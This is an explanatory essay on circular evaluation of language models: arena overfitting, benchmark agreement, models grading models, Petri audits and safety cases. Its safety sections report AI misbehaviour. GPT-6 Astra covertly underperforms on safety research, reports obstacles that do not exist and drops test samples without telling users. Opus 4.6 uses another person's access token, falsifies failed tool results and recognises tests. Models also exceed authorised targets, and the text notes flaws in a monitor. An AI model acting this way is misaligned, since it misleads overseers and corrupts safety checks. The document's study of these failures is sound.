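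| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved at the kind of request found in the arena but not in general.

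MMLU is a weak control, though, because practice on real conversations could make a model much more helpful in conversation without teaching it new facts. A better control would use open-ended requests from people who don't use the arena, with human judges. If the arena data included answers from OpenAI's models, preference leakage could also explain part of the gain.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment is not evidence about the arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a model as the judge. The objection is fair, but it weakens the case for Arena-Hard. Researchers trust it because it ranks existing models much as the arena does. If training on arena data can double a model's score on Arena-Hard without a similar gain in the arena, that agreement won't hold for models trained this way. If the gain does carry over,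 developers with more arena data have an advantage in the arena too. The experiment doesn't show which is true, since the team simulated the votes with GPT-4o.

Some of the gain would probably carry over, because users repeat one another. In January 2025, 7.3% of the requests Cohere had received from the arena in December came up again word for word.

Access to arena data is uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objects that the last figure leaves out open-weight models and puts the total for open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that the two estimates add up to. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use their arena data, but they don't show that any particular company trained on it.

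"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many private versions of a model in Chatbot Arena and published only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Such a company uses the arena both to choose its model and to score it, much like a translation team that tunes and evaluates with the same metric. Even if all the versions were equally good, luck would make the highest score too high. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average.

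As a test, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies, correctly, that this difference is within the margin of error, but a company still gains by publishing only the higher score. LMArena's stronger point is that the advantage is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes come in. New votes do correct for this kind of luck, because they weren't used to choose the model.

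### What the correlation depends on

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on which models the researchers compare. Spearman's correlation, the most common measure, runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. Suppose a new benchmark ranks ten models almost correctly but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every *d* is 1, so the correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. If the researchers had included only the top four models, the same mistakes would have given a correlation of 0.60.

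Published figures for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard vary just as much. *Auto-Arena* (2024) and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) both introduced new benchmarks and compared the two older ones with the arena again:

| Source | Models | Measure | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* | 38 | Spearman | 0.98 | – |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | Spearman, English votes only | 0.82 | 0.86 |
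| *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* | 20 or so | Agreement allowing for uncertainty | – | 90.8% |
| *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* | 10 | Agreement allowing for uncertainty | 64.4% | 75.5% |

How well a benchmark appears to agree with others also depends on the measure of agreement and the choice of reference. MT-Bench, an older benchmark with a model as the judge, has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena but only 22.6% agreement once uncertainty is taken into account. In *Auto-Arena*'s comparison, MMLU had a correlation of only 0.56 with Chatbot Arena, so a new test that closely resembled MMLU would agree well with MMLU but poorly with Chatbot Arena.

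*Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, another version of the paper by Perlitz and colleagues, analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that such choices can significantly change the result. The team released BenchBench, a software package that standardises the comparison, which makes it harder to pick a flattering reference. They also released a leaderboard that scores benchmarks by how well they agree with others. But benchmarks that share a source can all be wrong together, and a benchmark that measures something the others miss will get a low score.

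Two benchmarks can also agree for reasons unrelated to what they claim to measure. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that knowledge benchmarks often agreed with reasoning benchmarks as closely as with one another. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether both benchmarks used a model judge predicted their agreement well (a regression coefficient of 0.53), but whether they claimed to measure the same thing did not (−0.06).

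Correlations between benchmarks are more informative when researchers also predict where the benchmarks should disagree. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. A model that declines everything should do well on the first and badly on the second, and Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between the two.

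### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Some methods infer the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty from the same results. This sounds circular, since a question counts as hard because able models fail it, and a model counts as able because it answers hard questions. Psychologists have long used such methods, called item response models, to analyse exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

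expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The index can then place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other results connect them.

The method is legitimate because the results can contradict it. Suppose two benchmarks both have *a* = 1, and model A scores 88% on the easier one and 73% on the harder one. The benchmarks then differ in difficulty by one unit. If model B scores 73% on the easier one, its ability is one unit below A's, and the formula predicts that it will score 50% on the harder one. If B scores 80% instead, no choice of abilities and difficulties fits all four results. With 50 models and 40 benchmarks, there are up to 2,000 scores and only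 130 values to estimate, so the formula can fail in many places.

Desai and colleagues tested a simpler version of the formula, with *a* fixed at 1, on individual questions. They hid 20% of the results for a pair of benchmarks and predicted them from the rest, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by how often the formula gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised accuracy by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, but by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal. One number per model therefore summarizes reasoning and knowledge reasonably well, but summarizes refusal and over-refusal poorly.

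A good fit still doesn't show what the number measures. Scores for unsafe behaviour tended to fall as capability scores rose, but once the researchers reversed the unsafe-behaviour scores, a single ability number predicted both kinds of score almost as well as it predicted scores on two capability benchmarks. The formula doesn't establish whether that ability is intelligence, caution or something else. If every benchmark rewarded the same irrelevant habit, such as following a required answer format, the ability number would partly measure that habit, and the fit might even improve. To find out what the Epoch index measures, we need evidence from outside the scores, such as whether models that rank higher are more useful at real work.

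The arena's ranking uses nearly the same formula, with the opponent's ability in place of the benchmark's difficulty. It assumes conditions stay the same, but the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. Models that LMArena retired early were never tested on the newer mix. In a simulation of four models by Singh and colleagues, retiring one just before the requests changed was enough to alter the order of the others.

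### Models that rank one another

Item response models usually start from answers that someone has marked against a key. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead had eight models evaluate one another, without a fixed benchmark or human graders. Each model wrote a question with a reference answer, the other seven answered it, and every model graded all the answers except its own. The researchers ran the league five times in mathematics and five times in programming, at $2 to $3 per run.

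They report 70.7% consistency for the mathematics rankings. This is the average overlap between the top four models in different runs, so two runs that share three of their top four overlap by 75%. Choosing four of the eight models at random would give an average of 50%, or 57% if we count only the seven that answer each question. Consistency for the top model alone was 43.3%.

Even a figure of 100% would show only that the league gives the same result each time. If all the graders overrated long answers, the wordiest model could win every run. A low figure wouldn't prove the league wrong either, since each run had only eight questions.

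The better evidence comes from outside the league. At least three people checked each question and reference answer and found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent. The rankings also correlated with those from MATH500 (0.74) and LiveCodeBench (0.93), whose answers a program can check. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight models, but they could have shown whether the league reliably produced the wrong order, which the 70.7% figure could not.

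In programming, OpenAI's models gave one another's answers an average of 79.9 points and other companies' answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect both favouritism and better answers. Better answers probably explain most of it, since in the overall results the eight graders together gave OpenAI's models an average of 77.5 and the others 70.1.

### When grades alone reveal the true ranking

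Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when imperfect judges can recover the true ranking without any correct labels. Suppose a judge marks answers as right or wrong. It accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a smaller share *f* of the wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is *p*,

share marked right = f + (s − f) × p

We don't know a model's true accuracy, or how often correct and wrong answers are marked right. But as long as correct answers are marked right more often than wrong ones, the share marked right rises with true accuracy. If 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers are marked right, models with true accuracies of 70% and 60% score 65% and 60%, so their order is correct even though the first score is too low.

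This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. If it is more lenient with the weaker model and accepts half of its wrong answers, that model gets 68% and moves into first place. Vossler and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and right-or-wrong grading, either of these conditions is enough:

- At least one judge treats all the models alike, and is more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.
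- At least two judges do so for every model except themselves, and there are at least four models to rank.

The second condition can hold if a judge prefers its own outputs, but not if it favours related models or models trained on its outputs. The bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found would violate both conditions. Grades alone can't show whether a judge treats the models alike, so checking this requires some correct labels.

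With three or more possible grades, even a judge that treats every model alike may not be enough. Here are two models' results on 100 questions, with one point for a partly right answer and two for a right one:

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as graded | 25 | 60 | 15 | 90 |
| Model B, as graded | 38 | 30 | 32 | 94 |
| Model A, if the judge is too strict | 5 | 80 | 15 | 110 |
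| Model B, if the judge is too strict | 28 | 40 | 32 | 104 |

B is better if the judge is perfect, but A is better if the judge marks a quarter of all partly right answers as wrong. Both judges would have given the same grades, so more grading would not show which is better. The league's programming graders used a 100-point scale, so the guarantee for right-or-wrong grading doesn't cover them.

Vossler and colleagues therefore add assumptions about how judges behave and check how much the ranking changes when they vary those assumptions. On the science test GPQA, their method's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for a simple average of the judges' scores. But on a set of mathematics problems with three possible grades, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time under the strictest assumptions and 72% under looser ones.

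### Testing answers for coherence

Some questions have no agreed answer, such as how much a household should pay for cleaner rivers. Economists have long asked people such questions in surveys and checked whether the answers are consistent with one another. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these checks to six language models. Each model advised an imaginary household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy that would raise its taxes. Support should fall as the tax rises, and the policy should be worth more to the household if it improves water quality more or if the household is richer.

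Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the simplest check by recommending a yes vote all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons they valued cleaning up a whole region less than cleaning up just the local part of it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every check that the researchers could score.

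These checks can expose bad advice without an answer key, so they differ from Roxanne's no-lose investigation. But passing them is much weaker evidence of good advice than failing them is of bad advice. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income. The two models that passed also disagreed with each other. For a modest improvement to the local rivers, Sonnet 5's votes implied a value of $1,155 a year and Terra's $1,623, while people in the original survey valued it at $316.

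## Models that help to test their own safety

Most of the evaluations described so far compare systems to find out which is better. Developers also have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and they now use models for much of that work too.

A safety evaluation puts a model in situations where it could do harm, such as an unsupervised job with access to a company's email, and records what it does. Some evaluations test for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A single round can produce hundreds of thousands of transcripts, far more than staff can read, so developers have models play the users, read the transcripts and summarise the results. These models are often closely related to the one being tested, and sometimes are the same model.

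### Claude's part in evaluating Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release in February 2026, is unusually open about this. These are some of the jobs that Claude models did:

| Job | Model | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Playing users and simulating tools in test scenarios | Opus 4.5 | About 2,400 investigations |
| Scoring the resulting transcripts | Opus 4.5 | The same investigations |
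| Summarising transcripts from training, then rating the summaries | Sonnet 4.5 | Several hundred thousand transcripts |
| Monitoring Opus 4.6 while staff used it for programming | Opus 4.5, with help from Sonnet 4.5 | About 10% of its actions |
| Debugging evaluation software and analysing results | Opus 4.6 | "Extensively" |

Researchers still spent many days brainstorming ideas for the test scenarios, but Opus 4.5 turned those ideas into conversations and scored them. One of Anthropic's main conclusions was that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 was judging a comparison between itself and its successor. A preference for its own outputs could have shifted that comparison in its favour, and any blind spot the two models share would have made both look safer.

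The last row of the table is a complete loop:

```
Opus 4.6  →  evaluation software  →  Opus 4.6
```

Evaluation software sets rules such as how long a model gets for a task and which crashed runs to discard. A small change to either rule can alter a score without looking suspicious to a reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the software meant to measure its capabilities, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

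Anthropic nevertheless judged that the risk wasn't significant for Opus 4.6. It considers its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular if any of the results behind it came from software that Opus 4.6 had repaired. Some of the evidence came instead from staff who used the model in their own work. They sent in hundreds of observations, including a case in which it found another person's GitHub access token and used it without asking. These reports don't depend on the evaluation software, but everyday use is unlikely to expose a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high.

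The first reason is about motive, and Anthropic's other findings suggest that the argument depends on it. Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when researchers told it to. It also sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed, which could corrupt an evaluation even if the model had no hidden goal. A useful control would be to run the software from before and after the repairs on a model with a known fault. If the fault was harder to detect after the repairs, they would need a closer look.

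Anthropic has continued to evaluate new Claude models with older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 served as a grader and transcript reviewer in the evaluation of the later Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an entry in an online index to the Mythos Preview system card.

### Automated auditing with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source version of the method behind the first two rows of the table. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It works like this:

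1. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. In one, the model under test, called the target, advises a hospital and comes across a memo revealing that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. It also has access to a setting that turns off their monitoring.
2. An auditor model acts out the scenario. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the contents of files. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
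3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
4. Researchers read the transcripts that the scores pick out, then revise the scenario.

In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. To limit bias, five models took turns as auditor and judge, which made 25 combinations. The five were two Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

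The ratings depended somewhat on the judge. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but was closer to the other judges on the remaining targets. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Anthropic calls this slight evidence that some judges favour their own model family. Without human scores for the same transcripts, we can't tell whether GPT-5 was too lenient with OpenAI's models or the other judges were too harsh. The other judges also used instructions that Anthropic had tuned for Claude Opus 4.1.

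Averaging over the judges solves only part of the problem. If every judge favours its own developer's models equally, the biases of the Claude and OpenAI judges roughly cancel when we compare Claude with GPT-5, but not when we compare either with Grok 4 or Kimi K2, whose developers had no judge on the panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best safety results, and Grok 4 and Kimi K2 were among the worst for deceiving users. A slight bias probably doesn't explain the gap, especially since Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges, scored worst for deceiving users.

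Anthropic supplemented its Claude-only audit of Opus 4.6 with its *Petri 2.0* (2026), using auditor models from two developers and judge models from three. Opus 4.6 again scored at or near the top on the safety measures. This makes it less likely that the good result came only from Claude judging Claude, but all the judges could still have missed the same problem.

The auditor can distort the results too, because its writing may reveal that the scenario is a test. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic found that the word "curious" was 233 times as common in auditors' messages as in those of real users. Petri 2.0 added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

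### A blind spot inherited from the target

Some safety tests examine a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Developers usually build it from a copy of the model they want to inspect, because the copy already represents concepts in much the same way.

Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether such an oracle also inherits the target's faults. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), they built one oracle from a model with a fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but under-detected its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models given secret words.

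This is unusually direct evidence of a circular evaluation, because swapping the oracles showed that the fixations were detectable. Anthropic built its oracle for Opus 4.6 from an early snapshot of the same model, so the oracle may have been poor at finding faults already present in that snapshot. Faults that arose later in training should have been easier to catch. The size of the effect for Opus 4.6 is unknown, because a food fixation that researchers planted in a small model may not behave like a fault that arises by accident in a large one.

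### Covert underperformance on safety research

A model can also undermine safety work by doing it badly. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship model, was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November study of the problem at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

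The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

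OpenAI then removed some of Astra's attempts to see what was behind the gap:

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no sign of ethical doubt in the model's reasoning | 0.75 |

The last row suggests, but doesn't prove, that ethical doubts caused most of the gap. The attempts with signs of doubt may have come from the tasks that looked most dangerous, in which case removing those attempts would also remove the tasks with the largest gaps. Still, telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which is also consistent with overcaution. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's written reasoning.

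Mowshowitz also quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who argues that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. An open refusal delays the researchers, but if Astra secretly puts little effort into an attack on another model, the attack may fail and make that model look safer than it is.

OpenAI's records of everyday use include cases closer to a real evaluation. IT之家 reports that Astra sometimes removed test samples from safety evaluations, or narrowed an analysis, without clearly telling the user. Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of requests for safety work and 0.11% of requests for capabilities work. These rates are probably underestimates, because most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed the attempts in which Astra stated such a decision. OpenAI's automated monitors didn't flag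 most of the sessions that researchers had complained about.

None of this shows that Astra changed the result of an evaluation used to approve a release. The experiment measured how much programming work Astra finished, not whether the resulting safety scores were wrong or in which direction. It also didn't test whether Astra works differently when it is the model being evaluated. But developers who use a model to repair their tests need to know when it has left something out. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

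### Judging safety research

Even a model that tries its best may have poor judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

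Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

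Self-preference can't easily explain these results, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

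Choosing a promising research project is different from recognising a lie in a transcript, so a model could do badly on TASTE and still be a good judge in Petri. The TASTE result matters more for tasks such as deciding what to investigate next. In one part of the Opus 4.6 evaluation, Anthropic had a model do this about fifty times, each time reading the findings so far and proposing twenty new directions for the auditors.

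### Why developers accept the help

Developers use models for this work mainly because models are fast and can cover many scenarios. Anthropic reports that one experiment took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. A purely manual evaluation would be less circular but cover far fewer situations, and could miss more problems. Anthropic presents Petri as a way to find behaviour worth investigating, not as a substitute for careful human review.

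Human reviewers can catch a judge's mistakes, but which ones they catch depends on the transcripts they read. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, chosen in various ways. Reading the transcripts that a judge marked as alarming can reveal false alarms, but finding what the judge overlooked requires a random sample of the rest, as with the answer key of the engineering benchmark ERI. That sample must be large to catch rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of the remaining transcripts, people who read 300 of them at random have a 95% chance of seeing it, but only a 26% chance if it occurs in 0.1%.

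Anthropic also tested its auditing process on models it had trained to sabotage the company. The automated audit, with a human reviewer, identified them. This is much better evidence than a good score for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic knew the right answer and the audit could have failed. The audit's scores alone weren't enough to distinguish some of the dangerous models from ones that were merely unreliable, so a person had to read transcripts. The saboteurs were also overt, so the test provides less evidence about models that hide their intentions.

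### How independent the outside checks were

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. This avoided the most direct form of circularity, because neither company had designed its models around the other's private tests. As competitors, both companies had a reason to make the other look bad, but Anthropic's results didn't consistently favour its own models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 appeared better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more concerning than either Claude model tested. The tests covered models that were already public, so they couldn't have stopped a release.

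Even an evaluator that is completely independent of the developer may learn little if the model recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 before release and chose for itself what to look for. It found no sabotage of safety research, but it had only three working days and tried a limited number of scenarios. Opus 4.6 also correctly identified which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment because it saw so much evidence of this ability. Anthropic published both responses and released the model. Transformer reports that Apollo had similar doubts about its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

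Outside evaluators may also rely on the developer's tools or evidence. Anthropic notes that the Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, using the report itself, the system card and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic. METR could find flaws in Anthropic's reasoning this way, but where both rely on the same Claude-scored audits, their agreement doesn't count as two separate confirmations. METR also had its own evidence, including a measurement of how long a programming task Opus 4.6 can handle. That measurement helps to show what the model can do, but is weaker evidence of its aims.

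Closer access can come with restrictions. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked on OpenAI's devices and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators hadn't verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the problems.

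After Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 had debugged its own evaluations, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford called for independent evaluators "with real authority" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 1*). In all these cases, the developer decided how much access to give and what to do about the findings.

An outside test can produce very different results from the developer's own. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute also tested whether the two models would stay within bounds in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

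The two results are compatible, because the tasks were different and Astra's attacks became much rarer when the instructions listed exactly what was allowed. But OpenAI had based its test on a known incident. If it also trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure, its test could show a complete fix while the Institute's tasks exposed a related problem.

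## How to check a safety argument for circular support

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine many test results into one argument that the model is safe enough. Engineers in other industries write down such an argument as a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, quoted by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases can be so long that circular support can easily go unnoticed. One for air traffic control may run to over 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

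Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. An inability argument holds that the model can't cause a given harm, a control argument holds that safeguards would stop the model from causing it, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause it but won't. Other models may have helped produce the evidence for any of these arguments, for instance by grading capability tests, monitoring the model in use or scoring its behaviour.

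### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and a solution is an item of evidence. Suppose a company wants to show that its new model, M2, doesn't sabotage its users' work. Part of the safety case might look like this:

```
Goal: M2 does not sabotage its users' work
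  Strategy: argue from three separate tests
    Goal: M2 behaves well in simulated office work
      Solution: report on test 1
    Goal: M2 behaves well when repairing software
      Solution: report on test 2
    Goal: M2 behaves well in long unsupervised tasks
      Solution: report on test 3
```

A full GSN diagram uses rectangles for goals, parallelograms for strategies and circles for solutions, with arrows from each claim down to its support. The arrows in a dependency graph point from support to claim, starting with the models, data and people that the test reports depend on.

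### Fallacies in real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two of the researchers read each one independently and then agreed on a combined list:

| Safety case | Fallacies found | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 29 | Using the wrong reasons (16) |
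| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | Omitting key evidence (2) |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 14 | Fallacious use of language (6) |

"Using the wrong reasons" means citing evidence that doesn't support the claim. For example, the first safety case gave four premises for its claim that flight crew training was well designed, but three were only statements that someone had specified parts of the training.

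None of the 45 fallacies was a circular argument. The researchers still suggest that a reviewer might begin by checking for circular reasoning, which is the first category in the list of 33 fallacies they compiled from five existing lists.

Finding no circular arguments in these three safety cases is weak evidence that such arguments are rare. For the two airspace cases, the reviewers read only the main diagrams, eleven pages in all, and judged the form of the arguments, not how the evidence was produced. They also noticed very different fallacies. In the first safety case, one reviewer found 15 and the other 18, with only four in common.

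Greenwell and colleagues define circular reasoning as restating the claim as a premise, or defining a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true. A company that defined sabotage as whatever its judge marks as sabotage would be reasoning in a circle, since the judge could never miss a case. The definition doesn't cover a company whose judge shares the blind spots of the model it judges, because the problem there is in the evidence and not in the form of the argument.

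### Recording the doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build safety cases, partly to counter people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Whoever writes a safety case must search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it, and record how they dealt with each one. The case succeeds only if they have examined every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

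*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater: rebutting defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, undermining defeaters are reasons to doubt the evidence, and undercutting defeaters are reasons to doubt the reasoning. Suppose that M2's predecessor, M1, scored all three sabotage tests. M1 may not recognise the kind of sabotage M2 commits, which undermines each report. An unsafe model that fools M1 once will probably fool it every time, which undercuts the strategy of arguing from three separate tests.

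Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Whoever writes the argument then has to state premises they had taken for granted. The sabotage argument would need a premise such as "a model that sabotages its users' work would fail at least one of these tests", and the company would then have to find evidence for it.

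Evidence must also discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one popular measure of this:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if *c* is false. Strong evidence has a weight near 1. Evidence that is equally likely either way, like the readings of Roxanne's fuel gauge, has a weight of 0.

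Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether a program's output is correct. Suppose the engineers validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of the program, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The old validation doesn't show whether the oracle can judge output against the new requirements, so Bloomfield and Rushby give it a weight of zero unless the engineers know more about the changes. A judge that passed its meta-evaluation on older models is in a similar position, although zero may be too harsh if the new model behaves much like the old ones.

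### What a program can find

Software can check parts of a safety case. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translate an Assurance 2.0 case into a logic program. Arguments become rules, evidence becomes facts, and the program tries to derive the top claim. If it can't, it reports the unresolved defeaters. It can also look for contradictions and gaps. In a safety case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone system, checking the rule that every assessment must be complete showed that the security assessment had no record of completion.

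A program can find a circular argument too, if the text states every step of the circle. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that is supposedly safe because its development process meets a standard, while the process supposedly meets the standard because the system is safe. A program that starts at either claim and follows the links of support returns to the same claim. People may word the same claim differently, so the paper's method first translates every claim into a fixed vocabulary.

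M2's safety case would pass these checks for circularity because every path ends in a solution and no claim supports itself. M1 doesn't appear in the diagram, and the logic program would treat each test report as a fact. The program would report the problem with M1 only if someone had already recorded it as a defeater.

Graydon explains this limit more generally in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. Software can detect only flaws that would remain visible if meaningless symbols replaced all the words. In Graydon's example, a logic program starts from the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the fictional Desert Bank is a bank, and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The error is that "bank" refers to two different things. Hidden loops often have the reverse problem, where two names refer to the same model or to two models with the same flaws.

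Better records would let software find more of these loops. Graydon describes a proposal to attach searchable details, such as the severity of a hazard, to the parts of a GSN diagram. If the details for each solution also included the names of the models that produced it, a simple search would show that M1 scored all three tests. But someone would have to enter that information, and finding out whether M1 also wrote some of M2's training data might take much longer.

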